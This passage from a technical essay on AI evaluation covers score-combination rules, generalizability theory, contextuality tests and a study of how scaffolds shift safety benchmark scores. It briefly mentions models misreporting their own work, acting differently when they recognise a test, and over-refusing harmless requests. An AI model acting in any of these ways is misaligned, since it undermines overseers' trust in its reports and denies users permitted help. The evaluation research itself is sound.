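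They leave open whether the settings changed the models' preferences or only their guesses about what the user expected. The answer matters for claims about what a model values, but much less for claims about what will appear in the news articles it writes. On this evidence, an evaluator could report the broad order of a model's preferences without naming the setting, but would need to name it when reporting an exchange rate between lives and money.

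### How the rule of combination decides the ranking

A buyer who must choose one model still has to turn a row of results into one decision. For example, model X might score 0.9 in chat and 0.5 as an agent, while model Y scores 0.7 in both.

| Rule of combination | Model X | Model Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| 80% chat, 20% agent | 0.82 | 0.70 | X |
| 20% chat, 80% agent | 0.58 | 0.70 | Y |
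| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.70 | X |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.70 | Y |

If chat has weight w, the average for X is 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w), or 0.5 + 0.4w. X ranks higher whenever chat has more than half the weight. More precise testing could not settle the ranking, because the example already treats all four scores as exact.

The choice of rule matters here because each model is ahead in one configuration. If X were at least as good as Y in both, it would rank at least as high under all five rules. Real leaderboards include both situations. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) randomly reweighted the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the top model changed 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 models on the mathematics benchmark. On *SQBench*, the model Kimi K3 stayed first under every weighting tried, and only the middle ranks and the edge of the top ten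 changed.

The choice between a maximum and an average can matter just as much. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 16 small models of that period on many paraphrases of each instruction. On a rhyming task, two models shared first place with a score of 0.74 on their best paraphrase, but they averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 over all of them. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum to a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and the average to anyone who wants to know how robust a model is. For products with many kinds of prompt, they propose a combined score:

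maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

In the example with equal weights, this gives X a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and Y a score of 0.70, which breaks the tie in favour of X.

### Why capability takes a maximum and propensity an average

One reliable success is enough to establish a capability, so the maximum result across configurations suits capability claims. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different ways of prompting, steering or fine-tuning a model can bring out different fractions of what it can do, so the best result so far is a lower bound on its ability. Cherep and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on animals, where a failure to detect an ability was often due to the method. For a dangerous capability, the maximum is also the cautious choice, because someone who wants to misuse a model can look for the configuration that works best.

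The maximum has to come from configurations that fit the claim. X's score of 0.9 in chat is weak evidence that X can do the same work as an agent.

A propensity claim needs an average weighted by how people use the model. If u(c) is the share of use that takes place in configuration c and r(c) is the rate of the behaviour there, then

overall rate = Σ꜀ u(c) r(c)

Suppose a model misreports its own work in 1% of chats and 10% of agent tasks. If 95% of its use is chat, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. If agent tasks grow to half of all use, the rate rises to 5.5% although the model has not changed. The maximum, 10%, would be the overall rate only for people who use the model purely as an agent. It would still be the figure to use if a single case could do great harm, because the average can be low even when one configuration is dangerous.

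A propensity benchmark implicitly weights situations by how much of the benchmark they make up, even if nobody chose those weights. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a single propensity score is sensitive to this mix of situations, which need not resemble real use. Before a release, the developer can only forecast which weights will match real use. This is a practical reason to publish the separate results, so that users can apply their own weights.

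### Configurations that nobody has tested

The main objection to this view is that results from tested configurations give no information about an untested one. Companies write their own system prompts and connect their own tools, so the configuration that people use is rarely one that was tested. Evaluators also cannot test every configuration. Adding a sixth setting with three options to the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues would triple the combinations from 432 to 1,296 and the runs from 8,640 to 25,920. Equifinality makes the problem worse. Cherep and colleagues note that different policies can produce the same list of scores as well as the same single score, so two agents with identical results in every tested configuration could still behave differently in the next one.

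One reply is to accept the limit and test whatever configuration is going into use. Evaluators can do this well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks and estimated the reliability of each ranking, meaning the share of variation that reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold. It was between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models, which should also hold under other scaffolds. A company with one product needs only the first kind of ranking, but that kind is of very little use to a regulator who has to judge a model that many companies will build into different products.

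Another reply is to treat the tested configurations as a sample. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the method, generalizability theory, which asks how far a score carries over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The evaluator decides which range of configurations matters, tests some of them, and estimates how much the order of the models changes from one to the next. In the version that Hardy and colleagues use, even an unlimited number of tasks cannot raise the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark above

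σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n)

Here σ²_M is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, σ²_MA is the variance from the model-scaffold interaction, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the ceiling on reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

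This approach can give some information about untested conditions. Hardy and colleagues compared their model estimates with rankings on four benchmarks they had left out. The average agreement was 0.789, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.463 for a plain average of scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, so the individual figures are uncertain. The evidence is weaker still for safety scores, where *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) put the reliability of model rankings at 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

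This reply also concedes something to the single-scale view, because σ²_M is the variance due to the model itself. The remaining dispute is about how large the interaction is relative to σ²_M. One scale is a good approximation when the interaction is small, but a result should be reported with its scaffold when the interaction is large. The estimate also covers only configurations like those in the sample, so it may not apply to a new kind of memory. Nor does it apply to real use if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

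Evaluators can also investigate which parts of a configuration drive the behaviour. Cherep and colleagues describe a shopping experiment that altered prices, ratings and nudges on web pages one at a time, and found agents far more sensitive to all of them than people are. If that sensitivity is stable, evaluators can use it to predict how agents will behave in an untested shop. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found some stability of this kind. They pushed models towards either extreme of a propensity, such as seeking or avoiding risk, and the values they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Each value still depended on one part of the configuration, the state they had induced in the model.

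## The view that some sets of results admit no joint description

The third view holds that some sets of results cannot come from any single joint distribution, however precisely they are measured. Evaluators who report every configuration separately don't have to consider this, because they never ask whether the results fit together. Much of the theory comes from quantum physics, but the proofs use only tables of answers, so they apply to anything that people can ask groups of questions.

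### Three questions asked in pairs

Suppose an evaluator has three yes/no questions, A, B and C, and asks a model two of them in each session. Some sessions cover A and B, some cover B and C, and the rest cover A and C. These pairs are the measurement contexts. The model answers yes to each question half the time, regardless of which other question is in the session.

| Pair | Both yes | Only the first yes | Only the second yes | Both no | Answers disagree |
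|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

Every question has the same marginal distribution in both of its contexts, so there is no direct influence (a change in a question's marginal when its context changes). Any such change would have been enough to rule out a joint distribution.

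Now assume that a joint distribution over all three answers exists. Whenever A and C differ, B must differ from one of them, because B can only be yes or no. This gives

P(A ≠ C) ≤ P(A ≠ B) + P(B ≠ C) = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

The observed figure is 0.3, so no joint distribution exists.

The inequality applies to true probabilities, so sampling error can make the observed frequencies violate it even when the true probabilities satisfy it. With 100 sessions for each pair, the excess of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is too large to show whether the violation is real. The standard error falls to about 0.02 with 1,000 sessions for each pair.

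### Why two overlapping contexts always fit

If the evaluator had never asked A and C together, the problem would not have arisen. We can always join the tables for AB and BC through the question they share:

P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) · P(b, c) / P(b)

Summing over c recovers the table for AB, and summing over a recovers the table for BC. Where P(b) is zero, we set the whole expression to zero. The same formula joins any two contexts of any size, as long as both give the same distribution for the questions they share. If they share two questions, they must agree on the whole table for that pair, not just on each marginal.

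Joining the tables this way makes A and C disagree with probability 0.18. Other joint distributions fit the two tables with disagreement probabilities from 0 to 0.2. A third context in which the evaluator asks A and C together can therefore produce results that none of these distributions fit.

In the most extreme case, known as Specker's triangle, there are three yes/no questions and every pair of answers always disagrees. No single set of answers fits, because if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C must be the same. Sargsyan (2026), in *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models*, checked this by computer for all eight possible sets. More generally, the answer changes at each disagreement as we go round a loop of yes/no questions, and an odd number of changes cannot bring us back to the answer we started with. Four questions in a loop can all disagree with their neighbours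 because four is even.

Sargsyan concludes that software that builds a large causal model from separately fitted pieces has to check the whole set, because the pieces may agree wherever they overlap and still have no common model. Sargsyan built the example by hand, so it is not evidence of how often this happens in real data.

### Vorob'ev's theorem

The mathematician Vorob'ev worked out which arrangements of contexts are safe. According to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), a review of the field, he stated the result in 1959 and published a proof in 1962. The problem came from game theory. Barbosa (2014), in *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages*, presents the condition as a procedure:

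1. Strike out every question that belongs to only one context.
2. Drop any context that now lies wholly inside another.
3. Repeat until no questions are left or nothing more can go.

If the procedure removes every question, the arrangement is acyclic, and any results that agree on their overlaps have a joint distribution. If it gets stuck, at least one set of results on that arrangement agrees on its overlaps but has no joint distribution. Other results on the same arrangement may still have one. In the three-question example, a joint distribution would have existed if A and C had disagreed at a rate of 0.2 or less.

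With the contexts AB and BC, we can strike out A and C, which each belong to only one context, and then B. With AB, BC and AC, every question belongs to two contexts, so the procedure cannot start. Even an evaluator who asks every possible group of three from four questions can get results with no joint distribution. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) notes that arrangements of this type, which include every group except the full set, were pivotal in Vorob'ev's proof.

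The theorem also applies outside physics. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) shows that Vorob'ev's condition is the same as the one computer scientists use for databases, where the question is whether tables that agree in pairs could all be extracts from one larger table.

Evaluators could use the theorem to design their tests. If every session pairs the same question with one other question, the arrangement is acyclic, so a joint distribution exists whenever the shared question has the same marginal in every session. Because the design guarantees this, the existence of a joint distribution is not evidence about the model. The data also don't show how the other questions relate to each other. When the marginals agree, only a design with a loop can reveal that the results have no joint distribution.

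### Four questions and Fine's theorem

The best-known loop has four questions, K, L, M and N, and four contexts: KM, KN, LM and LN. In the physics version, one laboratory measures K or L, but never both, on a particle, while another measures M or N, but never both, on its partner.

We write yes as +1 and no as −1, and let E(KM) be the average product of the answers to K and M. It equals 1 if they always agree and −1 if they always disagree. The CHSH inequality, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, is

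E(KM) + E(KN) + E(LM) − E(LN) ≤ 2

If all four questions have definite answers, each answer appears in two of the four terms, so multiplying the terms cancels the answers and leaves only the minus sign. The product is −1, so one or three of the terms are negative, and the sum is either 2 or −2. A joint distribution is an average over such sets of definite answers, so the average sum cannot exceed 2.

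The minus sign can go on any one of the four terms or on any three, which makes eight inequalities. Any joint distribution has to satisfy all eight. The philosopher Arthur Fine proved the converse in 1982, so the inequalities are a complete test for this arrangement. *Holevo Classicalisation and Context Integration* (Waaijer and van Neerven, 2026) explains that, by his theorem, a joint distribution exists if the marginals agree and all eight inequalities hold.

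Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, give an example in which each answer is yes half the time. K and M always agree, K and N agree three-quarters of the time, and so do L and M. L and N agree only a quarter of the time. The CHSH sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 2.5. Their own proof that no joint distribution exists needs no inequality. K and M are both yes half the time. In each of those cases, at least one of the following must be true:

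- L is no while M is yes, which has probability 1/8.
- N is no while K is yes, which has probability 1/8.
- L and N are both yes, which has probability 1/8.

Together these cover at most 3/8 of cases, which is less than half.

Quantum theory allows sums as large as 2√2, about 2.83. Waaijer and van Neerven cite a measured value of 2.697 ± 0.015 from an experiment on pairs of photons.

### Global sections

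Abramsky and Brandenburger put all these cases into one framework. They start with a list of contexts and a probability table for each, and require the tables to agree wherever contexts overlap. A global section is a single distribution over answers to all the questions that reproduces every table. This is the protocol-independent joint profile described earlier. Results are contextual when no global section exists.

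They also prove that a global section exists exactly when a certain kind of hidden cause could explain the results. Let h be anything that varies from session to session but does not depend on which questions the evaluator picks. Given h, the answers must be independent, and each must depend only on its own question. For three questions, the joint distribution is then

P(a, b, c) = Σₕ P(h) P(a | h) P(b | h) P(c | h)

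Item response theory has this form, with latent traits in place of h. Therefore, no number of latent traits could reproduce contextual results if the traits and each question's curve stay the same in every context. An analyst would have to let the curves change with the context, and a question would then no longer count as the same item wherever it appears.

### The linear-programming test

For larger arrangements, a computer can search for a global section. The probability of each complete set of answers is an unknown, and each observed probability gives one equation. *Warring Contextualities* (2026) describes this as a linear feasibility problem, which means checking whether the equations have a solution in which no probability is negative.

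The three-question example is small enough to solve by hand. Unless all three answers are the same, exactly one of them is the odd one out. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that A, B or C is the odd one out. The disagreement rates require

- a + b = 0.1
- b + c = 0.1
- a + c = 0.3

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2b = −0.1, so b would have to be −0.05. Abramsky and Brandenburger show that whenever the tables agree on their overlaps, the equations have a solution if we allow negative numbers, so a joint description can fail only because probabilities can't be negative.

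The number of unknowns doubles with each added yes/no question, from 8 for three questions to more than a billion for 30, so a full test is practical only for small groups of questions.

### The contextual fraction

The contextual fraction measures how far a set of results is from having a joint distribution. It is the smallest share of the results that we must set aside for the rest to have one. To find it, a linear program assigns as much total weight as possible to complete sets of answers without exceeding any observed probability. The contextual fraction is one minus that total.

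In the three-question example, we can assign weight 0.7 to cases where all three answers match, 0.1 to those where A is the odd one out, and 0.1 to those where C is. The total of 0.9 is the highest possible because A and C agree in only 0.7 of sessions. In every other case, A and B or B and C must disagree, and those cases add at most 0.2. The contextual fraction is therefore 0.1. We can describe the results as a mixture of 90% from a joint distribution and 10% from an impossible pattern where A matches B, B matches C, and A differs from C.

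*The contextual fraction as a measure of contextuality* (2017) proves that the fraction also equals the largest violation of any CHSH-type inequality, as a share of the largest violation possible. The CHSH sum can be at most 4 arithmetically, and at most 2 if a joint description exists. In Abramsky and Brandenburger's example it is 2.5, so the fraction is (2.5 − 2) / (4 − 2), or 0.25.

### Contextuality-by-Default

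Everything so far requires marginals to agree exactly, which real marginals seldom do. Dzhafarov (2019), in *The Contextuality-by-Default View of the Sheaf-Theoretic Approach to Contextuality*, writes that quantum experiments routinely violate this requirement and that human behaviour always does. If we called every such case contextual, the word would mean only that the context matters. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2023), in *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, describe confusing direct influence with contextuality as a prevalent misconception.

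The confusion appears in *k-Contextuality as a Heuristic for Memory Separations in Learning* (Teo, Tomesh and colleagues, 2025). Their introductory example uses two English passages that both end with "That bat is black". The bat lives in a zoo in one passage and is for baseball in the other, so the sentence has two Spanish translations. They call this contextual, although their own definition requires the distributions for shared text to agree. In the terms used here, it is direct influence.

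Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed Contextuality-by-Default to separate the two effects. It begins by treating the answers to a question in different contexts as different variables. The three-question example then has six variables instead of three, since "A asked with B" and "A asked with C" are separate variables.

The next step is to find a coupling, which is a joint distribution over all the labelled variables that gives back the table for each context. Couplings always exist, because we can simply treat the contexts as independent of one another. The real test is whether a single coupling can make the two versions of every question agree as often as their marginals allow. If a question gets a yes with probability p in one context and p′ in the other, its two versions can agree with probability at most

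1 − |p − p′|

If one coupling reaches this limit for every question at once, the results are noncontextual. When the marginals are equal, the limit is 1, so the two versions of each question become a single variable and the coupling is a global section. The new definition therefore agrees with the old one wherever the old one applies.

The theory works with yes/no variables, so an analyst first has to break an answer with several options into yes/no questions. *True Contextuality in a Psychophysical Experiment* (2018) notes that a linear program can test any finite system of such variables.

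### The cyclic criterion

For loops, a formula replaces the linear program. In a cyclic system, each context contains exactly two questions and each question belongs to exactly two contexts. *Proof of a Conjecture on Contextuality in Cyclic Systems with Binary Variables* (2015) proves that such a system is noncontextual if and only if

s_odd − (n − 2) − Δ ≤ 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of questions, which is also the number of contexts.
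- s_odd comes from the average products of the answers in each context, with yes as +1 and no as −1. We put a plus or minus sign in front of each product, using an odd number of minus signs, and choose the signs that give the largest sum.
- Δ measures direct influence. For each question, we take the difference between its average answers in its two contexts, ignoring the sign, and add up the differences.

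A minus sign stands for a pair that disagrees. A definite set of answers cannot have an odd number of disagreements around a loop, so it must differ from the chosen pattern for at least one pair. A perfect match would score n, and each mismatch subtracts 2, so the limit without direct influence is n − 2. With four questions and Δ = 0, the criterion becomes the CHSH inequalities. The theory also covers loops of two, such as two questions asked in both orders.

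In the three-question example, the average product is 1 minus twice the disagreement rate, which gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The best choice of signs gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4, or 1.2. With n = 3 and Δ = 0, the left side of the criterion is 1.2 − 1 − 0 = 0.2, so the results are contextual.

Suppose instead that the model says yes to A 60% of the time when A is asked with C, but still half the time when A is asked with B, and that all three disagreement rates stay the same. The average answer to A is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of yes, so with C it rises from 0 to 0.2, and Δ = 0.2. The left side becomes 1.2 − 1 − 0.2 = 0, so the results are no longer contextual. The coupling below shows this. It needs only one column each for B and C because their marginals are the same in both contexts.

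| A asked with C | A asked with B | B | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.40 |
| no | no | no | no | 0.30 |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.10 |
| yes | yes | no | no | 0.05 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 0.05 |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 0.05 |
| no | no | no | yes | 0.05 |

The two versions of A differ only in the third row, which has probability 0.1. This is the lowest probability of differing that marginals of 0.5 and 0.6 allow. This difference raises the maximum possible disagreement between A and C from 0.2 to 0.3, the observed value.

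A modest shift in one answer can therefore account for the whole violation. A shift of 0.05 would account for half of it, and the results would still be contextual. An evaluator who ignored the shift, or adjusted the marginals to match, could report contextuality when direct influence is enough to explain the data.

The criterion can also miss influence, because Δ measures only the net change in each marginal. Suppose asking C alongside A turns 10% of the answers to A from no to yes and another 10% from yes to no. The context has changed a fifth of the answers, but the marginal stays the same and Δ is zero. A contextual verdict therefore means that the shifts in the marginals are too small to account for the results, though the context may still have changed individual answers.

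### Answers from separate calls

A sceptic can object that the problem should never arise for a language model. Many models are stateless between calls, so each call starts afresh and the output depends only on the text in that call. If an evaluator asks A, B and C in separate calls, the answers are independent, and

P(a, b, c) = P(a) · P(b) · P(c)

is a joint distribution that fits them. Waaijer and van Neerven use the same kind of product for contexts with no question in common. An evaluator who asks each question in its own call, with the same wording and settings every time, can never find contextuality.

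The objection is correct for tests run in this way, but such tests could not have produced the three-question example. Two independent answers that are each yes half the time disagree in half of all sessions. The disagreement rates in the example are 10% and 30%, so something must link the two answers in a session.

A shared cause alone does not make results contextual, either. Suppose the evaluator picks a persona at random for each session and includes it in every call. The answers will be correlated, but they are independent given the persona, so the persona is the h in the formula for hidden causes and a joint distribution exists. Contextual results can arise only if an answer depends on which other question is in the session, or if the choice of questions is tied to the hidden cause.

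When two questions are in one conversation, the answer to the second can easily depend on the first, because the model receives the first question and its own answer as part of the input. An analyst who pools results from several sets of questions, and treats a question as the same item in all of them, assumes that the answers share a joint distribution. A contextual result shows that this assumption is wrong. A sceptic may fairly reply that the model received different inputs, and that nobody should expect the answers to different inputs to share a joint distribution.

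If the evaluator fixes the prompts and removes all randomness from the model's answers, each question has one definite answer in each context. Dzhafarov points out that such systems are always noncontextual under Contextuality-by-Default. Any difference between contexts is then direct influence.

### A short program can produce contextual results

Another objection is that contextuality, if someone found it, would not imply that anything quantum was involved. An ordinary program can reproduce the three-question example in a few lines. It answers the first question in a session by tossing a coin, then stores the question and the answer. When the second question arrives, the program repeats its first answer with probability 0.9 if the pair is A and B or B and C, and with probability 0.7 if the pair is A and C. Otherwise it gives the opposite answer. Each question gets a yes half the time, and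 the disagreement rates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3.

Contextuality in a language model's answers is therefore not evidence of a quantum process. Contextuality is more remarkable in physics because experimenters have reasons to rule out the program's method. *Optimal classical simulation of state-independent quantum contextuality* (2017) explains that an ordinary system could imitate the correlations between distant particles only by sending signals faster than light, and contextuality in a single particle only by storing information between measurements. During a conversation, a language model's input contains such stored information.

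Physicists have calculated how much memory the imitation takes. A standard case is the Peres–Mermin scenario, a set of nine measurements arranged in a square. *Memory cost for simulating all quantum correlations of the Peres-Mermin scenario* (2016) shows that a machine with three internal states can reproduce all the quantum correlations for measurements that can be made together. This is less memory than the two qubits the usual quantum version needs. But *Memory cost of quantum contextuality* (2010) proves that reproducing the contextuality of two qubits in general takes more than two ordinary bits.

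Teo and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the number of hidden states a machine-learning model needs. They call a set of results strongly k-contextual if every way of sorting the contexts into k groups leaves at least one group with no complete set of answers that all its contexts allow. An ordinary model that reads its input step by step then needs at least k + 1 hidden states to avoid giving answers that the data rule out. The bound covers transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when they run at finite precision. It does not apply to models with quantum memory.

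For Specker's triangle, the bound is two states. One state cannot cover all three pairs, but two can, with one covering AB and BC and the other covering AC. For the three-question example, the bound gives no information, because every combination of answers sometimes occurs. The bound never exceeds the number of contexts, so it is a weak constraint on a large language model taking a short test.

The same reasoning suggests describing contextual results with more than one joint distribution. *The rank of contextuality* (2022) counts how many noncontextual descriptions are needed to reproduce a set of results. The three-question example needs two joint distributions, one for AB and BC and another for AC, and a rule for choosing between them. Waaijer and van Neerven call the general version of this "protocolwise" integration, which keeps the context as part of every result. They prove that it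 always works, even when no joint distribution exists for all the questions.

The third view is therefore close to the one that ties each result to its configuration, but it adds a test for when the context label is necessary. If a global section exists, an evaluator can drop the label without contradicting any of the results. Otherwise the label has to stay, and the evaluator can't predict from these results alone what the model would do in a session with all three questions.

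## Do prompts, formats and scaffolds change the scores?

When an evaluator keeps the questions but changes the rest of the protocol, the single-scale view predicts that scores will mostly shift by similar amounts across models. The view that ties results to configurations predicts that the shifts will differ widely from model to model. David Gringras, a researcher at Harvard University, tested these predictions on safety benchmarks in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

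### The same questions under four set-ups

Gringras gave six models 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for belief in common misconceptions, and a sycophancy set tests whether a model sides with the user's stated opinion. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful. The models were the versions available in February 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

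Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct, in which the model reasons and can use simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers.
- A critic scaffold, in which a second call to the same model reviews the answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the model may then revise it.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the results.

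After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. In direct use, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Gringras had built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. With Opus excluded, map-reduce still lowered the share by 5.6 points.

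The averages don't show the large differences between benchmarks. The table gives the change from direct use in percentage points, counting only questions that a model answered both ways.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

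The critic's average effect looks small because its gain on TruthfulQA offsets much of its loss on BBQ. The last row shows a gain under map-reduce, where GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests instead of 57.1%. But Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of harmful requests under map-reduce, down from 94.4%. Because 375 of the 500 requests are harmless, a model can gain overall by refusing less often, even if it also refuses fewer harmful requests.

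### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Under map-reduce, each call that answers a sub-question receives only that sub-question. The final call receives the original question, with its answer options, and the earlier answers. To find out where information was lost, Gringras recorded the inputs to every call in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions contained recognisable answer options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-question calls did, so the model was answering open questions for most of the process.

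Gringras then copied the options into every sub-question for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers in direct use and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. Missing options probably explain most of the loss for some models and none of it for Llama 4. However, the new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so the restored options may not account for all of the recovery.

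Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause. On another set of 200 questions, asking models to reason step by step changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

Scaffolds with the same name can affect scores differently. In a small test on 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's version of map-reduce but only 4 with a version built with LangChain, a popular software library for agents. In the LangChain version, the calls that worked on parts of the question also received the whole question.

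### Opposite effects on the same sycophancy questions

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it changed individual models' scores a lot. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
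| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The changes for Opus and Llama 4 differ by 35.6 points. Opus also went from leading GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points to trailing it by 13.6, so the effect depends on the model. The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, is missing because a provider served an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead.

Gringras found a possible cause in how models split up the questions. The sycophancy questions describe the user, and a model can carry that description into its sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the items, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. Opus resisted the user on 18.7% of the items where it included such mentions, compared with 46.0% of the rest. This is only a correlation, since the items that prompted the mentions may differ in other ways.

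### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

The map-reduce result led Gringras to test answer formats directly. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
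| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, the open-ended version scored about 5 to 20 points higher. The last two rows are comparison sets that test knowledge. The comparison set about AI had only ten questions, so its interval runs from −16 to +15 points and a sizeable gap is still possible.

The format also changed the ranking. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus on the multiple-choice sycophancy questions (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus did better on the open-ended ones (75.0% to 60.0%).

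In these comparisons, the marking changed along with the question. A program read the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could create a gap even if the tested models behaved the same way in both formats. The lower score on MMLU suggests that the judge was not lenient about everything, but it had separate instructions for each benchmark and could still have been lenient on the safety questions. Human markers who don't know which model wrote each answer could settle this.

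Part of the MMLU gap arose because three of the questions referred to answer options that the open-ended version left out. When Gringras dropped those questions, the gap in direct use fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

Another experiment gives better evidence of changed behaviour, because it kept the questions, format and marking the same. Three versions of a scaffold made the same four calls and differed only in their instructions for reviewing the answer. With minimal instructions, every model's BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of its accuracy in direct use. With instructions to search aggressively for bias, accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models had become too cautious, answering "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions whose passage contained the answer, up from 9.4%. Similar instructions about misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA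 score, by 0.4 to 18.7 points.

### When only the marking changes

An evaluator can isolate the effect of marking by scoring the same saved answers with two methods. In an earlier version of the study, Gringras used a keyword program to identify refusals. Gemini 3 Flash later scored the same 11,622 answers, and the two methods often gave different results. The keyword program tended to misclassify wordy refusals as partial compliance. It would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For example, it flagged leaked information in 39.3% of the intermediate calls examined, while Gemini flagged it in 4.4%.

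A small coding error can be just as damaging. In a comparison of two agent frameworks, a program that searched for answer letters read the pronoun "I" as option I. This lowered the score of the framework that wrote longer answers, and the gap between the two was 48 points. The gap fell to 15 points after Gringras fixed the error.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a fault of this kind on τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The benchmark compares the final database with the result of a reference solution. The scoring function ran the reference solution in the same database as the agent and did not undo the changes afterwards. This did not affect the benchmark's own score, because the function recorded the agent's result first. But Chen's test software scored each session again after it ended, when the database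 already held the correct answer.

Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions from all 4,320 sessions in a clean database, without rerunning the models. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. A scoring error can therefore look like an interaction between model and protocol.

Using the corrected scores, Chen also compared simulated customers writing in English and in Chinese. Overall success did not clearly differ, but the rate at which one agent's sessions broke down changed by a factor of two to ten. The effect of language reversed in a second set of tasks, about airlines.

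### How generalizability theory divides up the variation

Comparing two protocols on a few models shows whether the change in protocol affects those models' scores. Generalizability theory is a way to estimate how much each part of the protocol contributes to the differences in scores.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| Model B | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| Average | 74 | 66 | 70 |

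The overall average is 70. Model A averages 5 points above it, and Judge 1's marks average 4 points above it. If these two effects simply added, Model A would get 70 + 5 + 4 = 79 from Judge 1. It gets 82, and the extra 3 points are the interaction between that model and that judge. Because of the interaction, Judge 1 scores the models 16 points apart, but Judge 2 scores them only 4 points apart.

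A real study has many models, items, judges and prompts. The analyst estimates the variance of each kind of effect (its average squared size) and combines the variances in the generalizability coefficient:

G = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MI / n_I + σ²_MJ / n_J + σ²_MP / n_P + σ²_R / (n_I n_J n_P))

Here σ²_M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. The next three variances come from the interactions of model with item, judge and prompt, and σ²_R is the remaining variance, including randomness between runs. The numbers of items, judges and prompts are n_I, n_J and n_P. G is the reliability described earlier, now with separate terms for items, judges and prompts.

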